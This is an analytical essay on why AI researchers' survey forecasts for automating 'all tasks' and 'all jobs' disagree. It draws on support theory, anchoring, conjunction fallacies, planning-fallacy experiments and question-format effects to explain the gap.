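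The factor also differs between surveys. The same calculation gives about 5.5 for 2016 and 12 for 2022, although the job questions had the same order and nearly the same wording. A fixed list should have a fairly stable effect. But only 97 people answered the all-jobs question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so much of the difference could be chance.

### One job accounts for much of the delay

Grace and colleagues broke down the 2016 results by the region where respondents took their first degree. The table gives the number of years until a 50% chance of each milestone for the two regions with figures for both.

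| | Asia | North America |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 11 |
| Retail salesperson | 10 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 41 |
| **All tasks** | **30** | **74** |
| AI researcher | 109 | 124 |
| **All jobs** | **104** | **169** |

Respondents from both regions dated one job, AI researcher, decades later than all tasks. That job accounts for 50 of the 95 years between all tasks and all jobs in the North Americans' forecasts, and for the whole gap in the forecasts of respondents from Asia.

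Unpacking "some job still resists" can't explain a late date for AI researchers, because the question about them concerns only one job. The respondents also don't seem to have thought that occupations in general were harder to automate than tasks. They expected machines to be able to do a surgeon's job no later than they could do every task, give or take a year, but they expected their own profession to take longer.

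Support theory might still explain the exception. AI researchers know their own work in detail and can easily think of parts of it that machines can't do. They may not know surgery in the same detail. If so, they would unpack the possibility that AI research can't yet be automated without the questionnaire's help. Pride in their own work is a simpler explanation. In 2023, when respondents named a job likely to be among the last automated, they mostly chose jobs like their own or those of other scientists. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the life, physical and social sciences, with 77.

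Respondents who have just put the automation of AI research 124 years away, whatever their reasons, can't coherently give an earlier date for all jobs. The all-tasks group also had to include AI research, since it presumably consists of tasks, but nothing on the page mentioned it. Asking about a single well-chosen example could therefore move the date much further than getting respondents to pay more attention in general, because it commits them to a number.

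This explanation assumes that people notice the commitment, and some apparently didn't. The respondents from Asia dated all jobs five years earlier than AI researchers. If everyone had answered both questions coherently, the average curve for all jobs could never have been above the one for AI researchers, so its 50% year could not have been earlier. This holds for any set of people who answered both questions, so the small size of the groups doesn't explain the result. The most likely explanation other than incoherence is that some people skipped one of the questions. In 2023, respondents skipped the fixed-probabilities question about AI researchers more often than any other in the survey, with about 10% leaving it blank.

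### Did the two groups answer different questions?

A large gap might be coherent if the two groups understood the milestones differently. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest, based on testing the questions, that some people may have read "full automation of labor" as requiring adoption. A company might keep its human accountants for decades after software could replace them.

The wording gives some support to this. The fixed-years version is about the chance that full automation of labor "will happen", while the all-tasks version is about the chance that such machines exist. The paper on the 2016 survey describes the jobs question as emphasising the consequences for employment. But respondents were told at the top of the page to think about feasibility rather than adoption, and were reminded when they named the last occupation. (The 2016 questionnaire already included this instruction,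 though the paper on that survey left it out of its definitions.) Respondents in 2016 also expected the automation of truck driving in only 10 to 13 years. That would be very soon for machines to have replaced every driver, so most respondents were probably thinking about feasibility at that point. They could have changed their interpretation a few lines later, when they reached a phrase that sounds like a description of the economy.

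Adoption might also explain why the 2023 all-jobs answers cluster near zero and near certainty, since a misunderstanding that affected only some people would produce such a split. Unpacking could also produce it. If support for the alternative rises by a factor of 4, a 60% chance falls to 27%, while a 99% chance only falls to 96%. The answers of people who were already sure would hardly change, and everyone else's would move towards the cluster near zero.

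The preprint also suggests that people think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", though the evidence for this is weaker. According to Grace and colleagues, Toby Walsh asked roboticists and AI experts an almost identical all-tasks question in 2017. The median roboticist answered 2065 and the median AI expert 2061. Roboticists are unlikely to forget that some tasks are physical, yet their date was only four years later. In the 2023 survey, respondents expected a machine to be able to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years. When they named the last occupation to be automated, they mostly chose work done at a desk or in a laboratory.

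A third possibility is that "task" suggests something short and well defined. Writing a report is a task, but deciding which reports a company needs is more like a responsibility, and jobs include many of those. A machine could then do every task and still be unable to do a job. This fits well with one comparison from 2023, in which respondents gave an even chance that within 19 years AI could conduct a machine learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference. They put the job of AI researcher later than any of the 39 tasks, the last of which was 27 years away. The standards differ, since the paper only had to be good enough for a conference, while the machine researcher had to be better and cheaper than people. But the job also includes choosing the research question, which the task description supplied.

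The survey's definition doesn't draw this distinction. It treats a whole occupation as one task, describing full automation as the point when, for any occupation, machines could "carry out the task" better. Respondents may not have noticed this wording, and those in the all-tasks group never saw it. This reading still seems the most plausible of the three, because it explains why people would date research later as a job than as a task. It doesn't explain why they expected machine surgeons so much sooner than machine researchers, unless they see surgery as a set of well-defined procedures.

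### The missing clause about disruption

In the journal version of their paper, Grace and colleagues list two differences between the questions that might have affected the answers. One is the sequence of questions about jobs, and the other is the instruction to assume no major disruption to science, which only the all-tasks group received.

The exponential curve shows how much disruption the all-jobs group would have to expect for disruption to explain the gap. Suppose a disruption would stop AI progress for good. Without one, the chance of arrival within 93 years is 93%, so lowering it to 50% takes a 46% chance of disruption in that time. That is pessimistic, but not absurd over almost a century. However, the chance of arrival within 14 years is 33% without a disruption, and lowering it to the all-jobs group's 10% takes a 70% chance of disruption in those 14 years. The chance that a disruption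 has already happened can't fall from 70% to 46% as time passes, so no single expectation of this kind fits both forecasts.

The questions about single jobs didn't include the clause either, and respondents still expected some of those jobs to be automatable within 10 or 20 years. The missing clause probably adds a little to the gap for people who worry about catastrophe, and nothing for the many who didn't think about it.

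### Anchoring on the last answer

People often start from a number they have recently considered and adjust it too little, an effect known as anchoring. The last date respondents considered before the all-jobs question was for the hardest job they could think of. If they adjusted that date only a little, their all-jobs date would be late even if they had given no more thought to which jobs might be hard to automate.

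Anchoring is hard to tell apart from unpacking here, because both predict a late date after a hard example. It is also hard to tell apart from good reasoning, since the hardest job sets the earliest possible date for all jobs. But anchoring should also work with irrelevant numbers. If respondents first estimated when something unrelated and very distant would happen, such as the founding of a city on Mars, anchoring would make their all-jobs date later, while unpacking would not change it.

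### All professions without a list

Another question in the same surveys was close to one about all jobs, but it didn't list any. Respondents had to assume that the all-tasks milestone would be reached at some point, then estimate how likely it was that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would follow. In 2023, the median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

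Combining those answers with the all-tasks forecast gives a rough date. If both waits follow exponential curves and the second doesn't depend on the first, the combined wait has an even chance of ending within about 57 years, around 2080. The all-jobs forecast for the same year was 2116. Respondents therefore seem to have expected machines that are vastly better at every profession some 36 years before machines that are merely better and cheaper at every occupation. ("Vastly better" could mean either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so the first doesn't strictly entail the second, but it sounds like the harder target.)

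This suggests that asking about professions is not enough to produce the latest dates, and that something else about the all-jobs page matters, such as the list. But the conditional question also began with the definition of the all-tasks milestone, which may have led people to imagine one very capable system getting better at everything instead of machines automating many occupations one at a time.

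Survey respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues reported that, if progress continued at the same rate, the median area would get there in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all jobs. This is a median across separate fields, and the slowest field would take longer, so it doesn't show that the all-tasks date is right. But it suggests that most respondents didn't see their own field as a century away from human-level performance when they judged it by its progress, even though they gave a very late date for automating their own profession.

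### What the existing data could show

The anonymised answers that AI Impacts released allow several tests that nobody appears to have published.

The easiest test is to compare each person's date for all jobs with their date for the last occupation. Anyone who put all jobs earlier has contradicted themselves on a single page. If many people gave the same date for both, they were probably anchoring, or reasoning that the hardest job determines the date for all jobs. If most put all jobs several decades later, they must have thought that other jobs might take even longer, as unpacking would predict.

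A second test uses the random draw of tasks. If the 2023 all-tasks group saw narrow tasks first, AI Impacts unintentionally ran a randomized experiment on the effect of examples. If hard examples lead people to give later dates, those who drew the unsolved mathematics problems should have given later all-tasks dates than those who drew only games and songs. The 2022 survey provides a check, since its tasks came after the all-tasks question and could not have affected the answer. Finding this difference in 2023 but not in 2022 would be good evidence that examples change the date.

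The written comments could help decide between the rival explanations. AI Impacts asked one random subset of respondents how they had interpreted the question, and another which considerations had mattered to them. Someone who wrote that companies will be slow to replace their staff was thinking about adoption. The 2016 survey also recorded how long people spent on each page. If unpacking works by making people think about hard cases, those who spent longer on the questions about jobs might have given later dates, though people who take more time over surveys probably differ in other ways.

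### What a new survey could test

A new survey could better test the explanations by randomising the questions asked before each milestone. Some respondents would date all jobs without first seeing any individual jobs. Others would name a few hard tasks, without dating them, before dating all tasks. The explanations imply different results for these two changes.

| Explanation | All-jobs date without the questions about single jobs | All-tasks date after naming hard tasks |
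|---|---|---|
| Unpacking | Earlier | Later |
| Anchoring on the last date given | Earlier | No change |
| Adoption | No change | No change |
| Physical work | No change | Later if the tasks are physical |
| Narrow reading of "task" | No change | Later if the tasks are broad |
| Missing clause about disruption | No change | No change |

Naming tasks without dating them matters because it gives respondents no number to anchor on. Two further changes would distinguish between the explanations that predict no change in either column. Adding the disruption clause to the all-jobs question would test the clause directly. To test for adoption, the survey could ask each respondent for both the date when machines could do every job and the date when they actually will, so that the two are harder to confuse.

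A survey could also ask some people about both milestones, in random order. If they still put all jobs decades later, they probably see a real difference between jobs and tasks and could explain it. If the gap mostly disappears, it probably came from the wording. But people can give contradictory answers to related questions within a few minutes, as Hill's search planners did, so a remaining gap would not prove that they had a coherent reason for it.

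### Two comparisons that AI Impacts has run

No published experiment seems to have varied the jobs or tasks that come before the milestones. But AI Impacts randomised other wordings in 2023, and two of those comparisons are relevant.

In one question about AI safety research, half the respondents saw a definition with four examples of such research, and half saw the same definition with a fifth example, about reducing bias. All were then asked how much society should prioritise this research. According to Grace and colleagues, the extra example made no detectable difference among 1,329 people. This shows that a longer list doesn't always change AI researchers' answers, but they were stating a priority rather than a probability, and even the shorter definition had four examples.

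The other comparison is closer to a test of support theory. AI Impacts asked one group for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The average answer was 16.2%, and the median was 5%. A second group gave the probability that human *inability to control* future advanced AI systems will cause the same outcome. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause such a catastrophe, so the second probability should be no higher than the first. But the second group's average was 19.4%, and its median was 10%. With 1,321 people in the first group and 661 in the second, a difference in averages that large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 survey found the same pattern in much smaller groups, with averages of 15.7% and 20.5%.

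AI Impacts didn't design this as a test of support theory, but the theory allows for the result because a packed description can have less support than one of its parts. The result also suggests that AI researchers can make this kind of error when they forecast AI. Naming the mechanism multiplied the odds of the average answer by about 1.25 in 2023 and 1.4 in 2022, close to the factors for Hill's search planners. If naming hard jobs multiplies the odds that some job is not yet automated by about as much, the exponential curve puts the all-jobs date only four to six years later than the all-tasks date.

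## Why are some single tasks dated later than all tasks together?

If machines can do every task by 2047, they can do each one by then, so no single task should be forecast later than all tasks together. The AI Impacts forecasts break this rule for one task and two jobs.

The task is to solve one problem from a list of long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a prize of a million dollars each. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents put a 50% chance of this 27 years away, three years later than all tasks. (AI has since solved problems of this kind, but a forecast can be wrong without being inconsistent.)

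In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace and colleagues rank the milestones by date without giving years for the jobs. The jobs of surgeon and AI researcher both come after all tasks and after the mathematics problem. In 2016, only the job of AI researcher was clearly dated later than all tasks. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from Europe put the automation of that job 80 years away, while those from Asia and North America put it 109 and 124 years away. All three figures are far later than the whole sample's 45 years for all tasks.

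| Survey | Task or job | Answers (roughly) | Years until a 50% chance | Years for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Surgeon | 100 | 37 | 45 |
| 2016 | Prove theorems for a top journal | 30 | 43 | 45 |
| 2016 | AI researcher | 100 | 80 to 124 | 45 |
| 2023 | Prove theorems for a top journal | 250 | 22 | 24 |
| 2023 | Solve a long-standing open problem | 250 | 27 | 24 |
| 2023 | Surgeon | 770 | More than 27 | 24 |
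| 2023 | AI researcher | 770 | More than 27 | 24 |

Surgeons changed places with all tasks between the two surveys. The all-tasks date moved 14 years earlier and the date for surgeons moved later.

### Near ties are suspicious too

In both surveys, respondents expected machines to prove publishable theorems about two years before being able to do every task. That order is logically consistent, but it leaves very little time for any tasks that remain.

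Suppose a forecaster in 2023 accepted the reported dates for two of the tasks, 27 years for the open problem and 17 years for wiring a new house. If the chance of machines doing each task follows an exponential curve and the two are independent, machines have an even chance of doing both within about 39 years. If a single invention would bring both, the figure is 27 years. All tasks include these two and thousands of others, so this forecaster's date for all tasks should be at least 27 years away and probably much more. The respondents' figure was 24, so the inconsistency is probably larger than the three-year gap between 24 and 27.

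### The neglected route

Machines could come to solve an open problem by 2047 in two ways. They might do it while other tasks are still beyond them, perhaps with a system built for mathematics. Or they might be able to do everything by then, mathematics included. Call these possibilities N (narrow) and G (general), and call the task itself A. N and G can't both be true, and together they cover every way for A to happen, so:

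$$P(A)=P(N)+P(G)$$

A coherent forecaster can't give A a lower probability than G. But "machines solve an open problem by 2047" is a packed description that mentions neither route. According to *Support Theory*, such a description can't have more support than its parts combined, but the theory sets no minimum. A forecaster who thinks only of mathematical software when reading about a mathematics problem will give A the support of N alone, which may be less than the support of G.

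For example, suppose G has support of 3, N has support of 2.5, and the alternative in each question has support of 3. People asked about all tasks would answer 3/(3+3), or 50%. People asked about the open problem would answer 2.5/(2.5+3), or 45%, if they thought only of the narrow route, and 5.5/(5.5+3), or 65%, if they gave both routes full support.

Respondents probably don't ignore the general route completely. If they give it a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the support for the task is:

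$$s(A)=s(N)+w\,s(G)$$

This is less than s(G) only if s(N) is less than (1 − *w*) times s(G). Brenner and Koehler found an average weight of 0.64 for possibilities packed into a residual. If the same weight applies here, the support for the narrow route must be less than 36% of the support for the general one. Single tasks should therefore be dated later than all tasks together only when a specialised system looks unpromising. This fits the survey, in which 38 of the 39 tasks were dated earlier than all tasks together. A robot that only folds laundry is much easier to imagine than a program that settles a famous conjecture but can't do most other intellectual work. Still, this is a weak test, because almost any explanation would predict inconsistent dates for the hardest tasks.

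The same kind of neglect could also make the all-tasks date too early. The alternative to G is that machines still cannot do at least one task, which might be solving an open mathematics problem. Most people who dated all tasks were not shown such a problem. The inconsistency could therefore come from either question or from both.

### Naming the general route

If respondents date a single task too late because they overlook the possibility that a general system will do it, mentioning that possibility should make their dates earlier. A survey could ask half its respondents the usual question, and ask the others when machines will solve an open problem "whether with a system built for mathematics or with one that can do every task". Both versions describe the same event, so coherent respondents would give the same date.

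A modest unpacking effect would be enough to remove the gap in mathematics. On an exponential curve, even the smaller factors from the experiments with professionals, 1.2 or 1.3, would bring the forecast down from 27 years to between 22 and 24, the same as the forecast for all tasks or slightly earlier.

The 2016 dates for AI researchers would require a larger effect. Naming the general route would have to multiply the odds by about 2.1 for respondents from Europe and 3.5 for those from North America to bring the dates down to 45 years. Factors that large came mostly from experiments in which people gave a separate number for each part.

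Naming the route could have the opposite effect on some respondents. Weak examples can lower a judged probability, and a researcher who thinks machines will never do everything may find the longer question less plausible than the short one. The experiment should therefore record what each person thinks of the general route and test for the predicted shift among those who take it seriously.

### Bank tellers and seven-letter words

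"Machines can do everything, including solving an open problem" is a more specific event than "machines can solve an open problem", yet respondents gave it an earlier date. This has the form of a conjunction fallacy. In the best-known example, from Tversky and Kahneman, 142 undergraduates were told about Linda, who is outspoken and socially conscious. 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

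Another of their examples is closer to the neglected route. They asked people how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they expected in four pages of a novel, and the median estimate was 13.4. Other people estimated the number of seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, with a median of 4.7. Every word in the first group also belongs to the second, but "n as the sixth letter" brings few words to mind. When students had a minute to list examples, they produced an average of 6.4 words ending in "-ing" and 2.9 with "n" in sixth place. In support theory, a category can likewise get less support than one of its own parts because its description may not bring that part to mind.

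Linda seems to be a different case, because nobody needs reminding that a bank teller can be a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge her by resemblance, meaning how well each description fits her personality. Feminism fits Linda and bank telling doesn't, so adding feminism improves the match. One group of students ranked eight descriptions by how closely Linda resembled a typical member, and their average rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with other people's rankings by probability. When the experimenters replaced the sketch of her personality with just "a 31-year-old woman", almost nobody made the mistake.

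Support theory can describe Linda too, since it doesn't specify where support comes from, but the two explanations differ in what they imply for a survey. A reminder of the general route should help respondents who overlook it, while those who judge by resemblance may make the error even with all the relevant possibilities in mind. A researcher in 2023 may have compared each future with the chatbots of the time, which could discuss almost anything but often made mistakes in long proofs. Machines that do everything might have seemed a more natural continuation of those chatbots than a machine that settles a century-old conjecture. To test this, a separate group could rate how well each milestone fits the recent course of AI. If those ratings predicted the dates better than ratings of how easily people could think of a route, resemblance would be the better explanation.

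Mentioning the part helped somewhat even in the Linda problem. In one comparison, three groups rated the probability of different statements on a nine-point scale. "Linda is a bank teller" averaged 3.3, the same statement with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" averaged 3.9, and the statement that she is a feminist bank teller averaged 4.5. The longer wording therefore halved the gap between the bank teller and feminist bank teller ratings. A survey question that names both routes to an open problem might likewise remove only part of the inconsistency.

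### Floods, Poland and oil

Tversky and Kahneman also tested forecasts. In April 1982, they asked 245 students about events in the following year. Half the students judged the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. The other half judged the probability of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood.

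They then put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Those asked about a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union gave it an average probability of 0.14%. Those asked about a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations gave 0.47%. For a 30% fall in American oil consumption, the average was 0.22% alone and 0.36% when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

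As with the AI milestones, different people judged the two versions, and they gave an event a higher probability when it happened by a named route than when it could happen by any route. The odds were higher by a factor of 1.4 for the flood, 1.6 for oil and 3.4 for diplomatic relations. These are very small probabilities, and the same factors may not apply to milestones that people consider as likely as not.

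Tversky and Kahneman concluded from similar problems about crimes that suggesting a motive tends to make an act seem more probable if the motive explains the act well, seems fairly likely itself, and doesn't come to mind unprompted. They suspected that the effect for oil was smaller because a fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices.

Machines that can do every task would certainly be able to solve a mathematics problem, and the average respondent gave such machines an even chance of existing by 2047. But respondents may not need prompting to think of them. In the first two surveys, many had answered the question about all tasks a few pages before they reached the single tasks. If they still overlooked these machines when dating single tasks, they had probably failed to connect the two questions rather than forgotten that such machines were possible.

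### When the general route became more likely

The changes between 2022 and 2023 roughly test whether respondents count the general route. If they do, a large rise in the probability they give to machines that can do everything should usually lead them to expect hard single tasks sooner too. Grace and colleagues compared the two years' answers to the fixed-probabilities questions, using averages that leave out the most extreme answers.

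| Milestone | Years closer in 2023 than in 2022 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 12.5 | 7.6 to 17.4 |
| Prove theorems for a top journal | −0.1 | −7.4 to 7.2 |
| Surgeon | 5.9 | 0.3 to 11.6 |
| AI researcher | 21.8 | 8.6 to 35.1 |

The date for theorems hardly moved, as the neglect account would predict. But the interval is wide enough to be consistent with a shift of several years, and the dates for both jobs moved earlier.

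The theorem result could also be coherent. Perhaps respondents in 2022 expected machines to master mathematics long before some other tasks, and ChatGPT then led them to expect those other tasks sooner. The all-tasks date could then move a long way without changing the date for mathematics. The comparison is therefore only mild evidence that respondents treat a hard task and machines that do everything as separate subjects.

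### Could three years be noise?

Only about 250 people dated the open problem, compared with 1,714 for all tasks together. The published results give no margin of error for the 27 years. An error of several years in the open problem's date seems quite possible, since the interval for the change in the theorem date is almost 15 years wide, though part of that width comes from the smaller 2022 sample. The earlier surveys also didn't include the problem, so no other wave can confirm the gap.

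Small differences in the questions could also matter. Grace and colleagues found that changing only the format moved the all-tasks date from 17 years away to 34. The disruption clause, which only the all-tasks questions included, could also contribute. On an exponential curve, an 8% chance of a disruption that halts progress within 27 years would be enough to produce the three-year gap.

The 2016 gap for the job of AI researcher is much harder to attribute to noise. In all three regions, the date for that job was at least 35 years later than the date for all tasks, and it was still later in 2023, when about eight times as many people answered. The individual regional dates for 2016 are imprecise, since each is based on only 25 to 30 people if those who answered the jobs questions came from the same mix of regions as the whole sample.

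### Problems that people can't solve either

The all-tasks milestone compares machines with human workers. If no human could ever solve any of the open problems, machines might outdo people at everything people can do and still not solve any of them. In that case, the rule at the start of this section would not apply to this task.

We can calculate how much doubt this objection needs. Let *c* be the probability that machines have solved an open problem by a given year if they can do everything else by then, and let *r* be the same probability if they can't. Then:

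$$P(A)=c\,P(G)+r\,(1-P(G))$$

After 24 years, P(G) is 50% and P(A) is 46%, assuming P(A) follows an exponential curve that reaches 50% after 27 years. So *c* and *r* must add up to 0.92. If respondents think machines have a 30% chance of solving an open problem before they can do everything else, respondents can give machines that outdo people at everything else only a 62% chance of having solved one.

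That seems low, because the task requires solving only one problem from a list, and mathematicians occasionally solve such problems. Grigori Perelman, for instance, proved the Poincaré conjecture, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in the early 2000s. Machines that were better and cheaper than every mathematician could work on the entire list at once. But they might still need several years. A respondent who expected such a delay, and saw little chance that a specialised system would solve one of the problems earlier, could coherently date the open problem three years after all tasks.

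This objection may well explain the mathematics result, but it can't explain the dates for surgeons and AI researchers, since people already do both jobs.

### What counts as "every task"?

Respondents may not take "every task" literally. They may think of the ordinary work that fills most people's days and never consider whether the phrase includes proving the Riemann hypothesis. Tversky and Kahneman had a similar problem in an early study, where most people thought a description was more likely to fit a physical education teacher than a teacher. This looks like a conjunction fallacy, but people often use "teacher" to mean a classroom teacher, much as they use "animal" to exclude insects. Tversky and Kahneman couldn't tell whether the answers were errors or misunderstandings.

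A loose reading of "all tasks" would make the mathematics forecast consistent. This explanation is less convincing for the two jobs, because AI researchers are unlikely to forget their own work when they think about what people do. But they may not think of a whole job as a task. That narrow reading also seemed the most plausible misunderstanding behind the gap between the forecasts for all jobs and all tasks.

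In another experiment, physicians judged a patient more likely to have a rare symptom together with a common one than to have the rare symptom at all. Tversky and Kahneman asked them whether they had assumed that a symptom listed alone was the patient's only symptom, and 60 of the 62 who answered said they hadn't. When the experimenters showed another group of physicians their own contradictory answers, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and nobody defended them. A survey of AI researchers could also ask respondents whether they took "every task" to include open problems in mathematics, and then show them any of their dates that conflict.

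Researchers can already do part of this check with the anonymised 2023 answers. If the survey assigned its questions independently, about 150 people gave dates for both the open problem and all tasks. If very few of them gave the open problem a later date, the published gap would probably come from differences between the groups who answered each question. If many did, researchers could then ask similar people whether they had made a mistake or had never meant "all tasks" to include such problems.

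## Does dividing up a project or a time span change the predicted date?

Participants in most unpacking experiments estimate probabilities, but people usually quote AI forecasts as dates. Psychologists have found that listing a task's steps often makes people estimate that it will take longer. Survey researchers have also compared two ways of asking for a date, one of which divides the future into set periods. In 2023, the choice between them moved the predicted date for AI being able to do all tasks by 17 years, in the opposite direction from what support theory seems to predict.

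### Christmas shopping

People commonly underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks took longer. This is called the planning fallacy. According to *Backward planning*, a paper on whether planning back from a goal makes predictions more realistic, researchers have documented it for a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks. Kahneman and Tversky attributed it in 1979 to an "inside view", in which people imagine how this particular task will go instead of asking how long similar ones took. Another explanation is that people do consider similar tasks but misremember how long they took.

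Kruger and Evans (2004), in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate*, drew a further explanation from support theory. Someone who doesn't break a packed description such as "Christmas shopping" into parts may overlook some of them. Kruger and Evans asked one group how many days they would take to finish their Christmas shopping. Another group first listed the people they planned to buy gifts for, and gave longer estimates.

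The longer estimates fit the theory because the shopping is finished only when the shopper has bought every gift. Listing the recipients unpacks the possibility of being late, since missing a gift for any one of them would leave the shopping unfinished on Friday. Listing occupations should make forecasters predict a later date for all jobs for the same reason.

The shoppers also wrote their own lists, so they couldn't have taken the experimenters' choice of examples as a hint. Being asked for a list might still have suggested that the task was big.

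The effect doesn't always appear. Huang (2021) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to unpack a to-do list, and found no evidence that this reduced the planning fallacy.

### Bold type and phonetic symbols

Naming an untypical example can lower a probability judgment, as in the question about children who hate horses. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (2014), Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas looked for a similar pattern in time estimates. They asked 152 students at the University of Trento how many minutes they would need to make an unformatted dictionary entry match a formatted one. Some students read only that description. Others also read that the work included adding italics and boldface, and a third group read instead that it included adding special phonetic characters.

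Everyone could see both versions of the entry, so the extra words gave no new information. Even so, the students who read about italics gave significantly shorter estimates than both other groups. Those who read about phonetic characters gave the longest estimates, but the paper reports no significant difference between them and the students who got no example, so the effect of mentioning those characters is less certain.

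The position of a step also mattered. In another experiment, 101 students imagined that it was noon, they had just been jogging, and someone they had recently met would pick them up for a date at seven. Some estimated how long they would need to take off their jogging clothes and do everything else to get ready. Others estimated how long they would need to put on their chosen clothes and do everything else. The students who read about undressing gave longer estimates and planned to start earlier. In their own lists of activities, undressing took about four minutes, too little to explain the difference.

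Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that the named step acts as a reference point, and that people imagine what comes after it more fully than what comes before. The students who read about the last step listed about as many activities as the others but gave each one less time, so they hadn't forgotten the earlier steps. In a further study, naming typical steps made no difference, whether they came early or late.

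Support theory doesn't explain this effect of order, because the parts of a category such as "natural causes" don't come in a sequence. If the effect extends to technology, respondents could predict later dates for automating a job when a survey mentions an early step, such as collecting data on how people do the job, than when it mentions a late step, such as making the machines cheap.

### From errands to a research field

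Forgetting part of a task always shortens the estimate if the parts are done one after another, but not if they are done at the same time. Someone with errands of 20, 30 and 60 minutes needs 110 minutes, and forgetting any of them makes the estimate too short. Now suppose three research teams start at the same time and need 20, 30 and 60 years to automate three different jobs. All three jobs will be automatable after 60 years. Forgetting the 20-year job doesn't change that estimate, but forgetting the 60-year job shortens it to 30 years.

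A list of jobs should therefore change the predicted date for all jobs mainly if it reminds people of the slowest job, as the survey question about the last occupation does. The comparison is imperfect because some research has to wait for other research, and those delays add up.

A shopper also knows who needs a present, while nobody can list the discoveries that AI still requires. Even a long list of research problems may leave out the ones that will cause most of the delay.

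The effect of unpacking may also depend on the kind of uncertainty. In a conference poster, Carney (2023) reports that unpacking lengthened time estimates only under aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, such as traffic on the way to the shops. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something that is already settled. AI forecasts involve both, but much of the uncertainty seems to be about how hard the remaining problems are, which is mostly epistemic. If Carney's result holds up, unpacking may affect predicted AI dates less than it affects time estimates for errands.

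Distance in time could have the opposite effect. In a University of Waterloo thesis, Moher connects unpacking with construal level theory, which holds that people think about near events in concrete detail and distant events more abstractly. If so, people would picture a milestone decades away in less detail than this year's shopping, so listing the steps towards it would add more.

The errand studies make it more plausible that a list can change a predicted date and that the choice of examples matters, but they don't show how many years the date would move. Their participants also made predictions about their own work, so a wish to finish soon may have affected their answers, whereas AI researchers mostly forecast work that others will do.

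One result from the AI surveys suggests that the gap between forecasts for all tasks and all jobs doesn't depend on asking for a length of time. Respondents who got fixed-probabilities questions gave a number of years, as the shoppers did, and dated all jobs much later than all tasks. But the gap also appears among respondents who gave probabilities. According to Adamczewski, their median chance of arrival within 20 years was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all jobs.

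### Seventeen years or thirty-four

Coherent forecasters would give the same date in both formats. In the 2023 survey, the aggregate forecast for all tasks reached 50% after 17 years among the 875 people who answered fixed-probabilities questions, and after 34 years among the 837 who answered fixed-years questions. The published figure of 24 years combines the two groups. The 17-year gap between the formats is larger than the 13-year shift in the all-tasks date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

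The raw answers show the same pattern. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answers were a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Drawing straight lines between those points gives a rough probability for each year in the other format.

| Years ahead | Median fixed-years answer | Implied by the median fixed-probabilities answers | Odds in the second format divided by odds in the first |
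|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 23% | 2.7 |
| 20 | 30% | 50% | 2.3 |
| 40 | 50% | 77% | 3.3 |

The format therefore changes the odds by a factor of about 2 to 3, as much as judging the parts of an event separately did in many experiments. The answers about all jobs differ in the same direction. People who got fixed-years questions gave a median chance of 10% within 50 years, compared with about 23% implied by the other format. For retail salespeople, the median fixed-years answer was a 50% chance by 2043, but about 85% of those who got the other format gave that year or an earlier one for a 50% chance.

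In 2016, Grace and colleagues found that question format affected forecasts in all their prediction questions and in pilot studies. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* adds that Mechanical Turk workers showed the same effect, so it isn't limited to AI researchers. AI Impacts writes that it has not seen the bias elsewhere, although the paper on the 2016 survey cites earlier examples from forecasting research.

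A team that included two of the 2016 survey's authors found the same effect in 2019. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked machine learning researchers when machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Fixed-probabilities questions produced timelines 57% shorter than fixed-years questions. In a statistical model that also included the respondents' backgrounds, question format was the only significant predictor of the dates they gave.

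The exception is a May 2024 survey. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, meaning the ability to perceive and feel from its own point of view. They fitted a curve to each person's answers, and the median dates did not differ significantly between the formats.

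The researchers' raw answers differ less uniformly between the two question formats than in the other surveys. Those given dates put the chance at 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Those given probabilities put a 10% chance at 2030, a 50% chance at 2050 and a 90% chance at 2100. A straight line between their 2030 and 2050 answers gives about 18% by 2034. Giving people dates produced a flatter curve, with a slightly higher probability in the near future and a lower one by the end of the century.

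### Support theory predicts the opposite

In the question "how likely is this by 2043?", the focal hypothesis is arrival by 2043. The residual packs together every later year and the possibility that the milestone never arrives. Packing should reduce the residual's support, which would raise the probability of arrival by 2043 and make the forecast date earlier, but the surveys found later dates.

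To see how large the conflict is, suppose that people who give a year for a 50% chance look for the point at which the two sides seem equally well supported. For all tasks, the median respondent put that point 20 years away. A person who is asked directly about the next 20 years should then give a probability of:

$$\frac{s}{s+ws}=\frac{1}{1+w}$$

Here *w* is the weight on the residual. With the average weight of 0.64 that Brenner and Koehler found, the answer would be 61%. The actual median was 30%, which requires a weight of 2.3. A weight that high would mean that the residual gains support from being packed, which support theory rules out.

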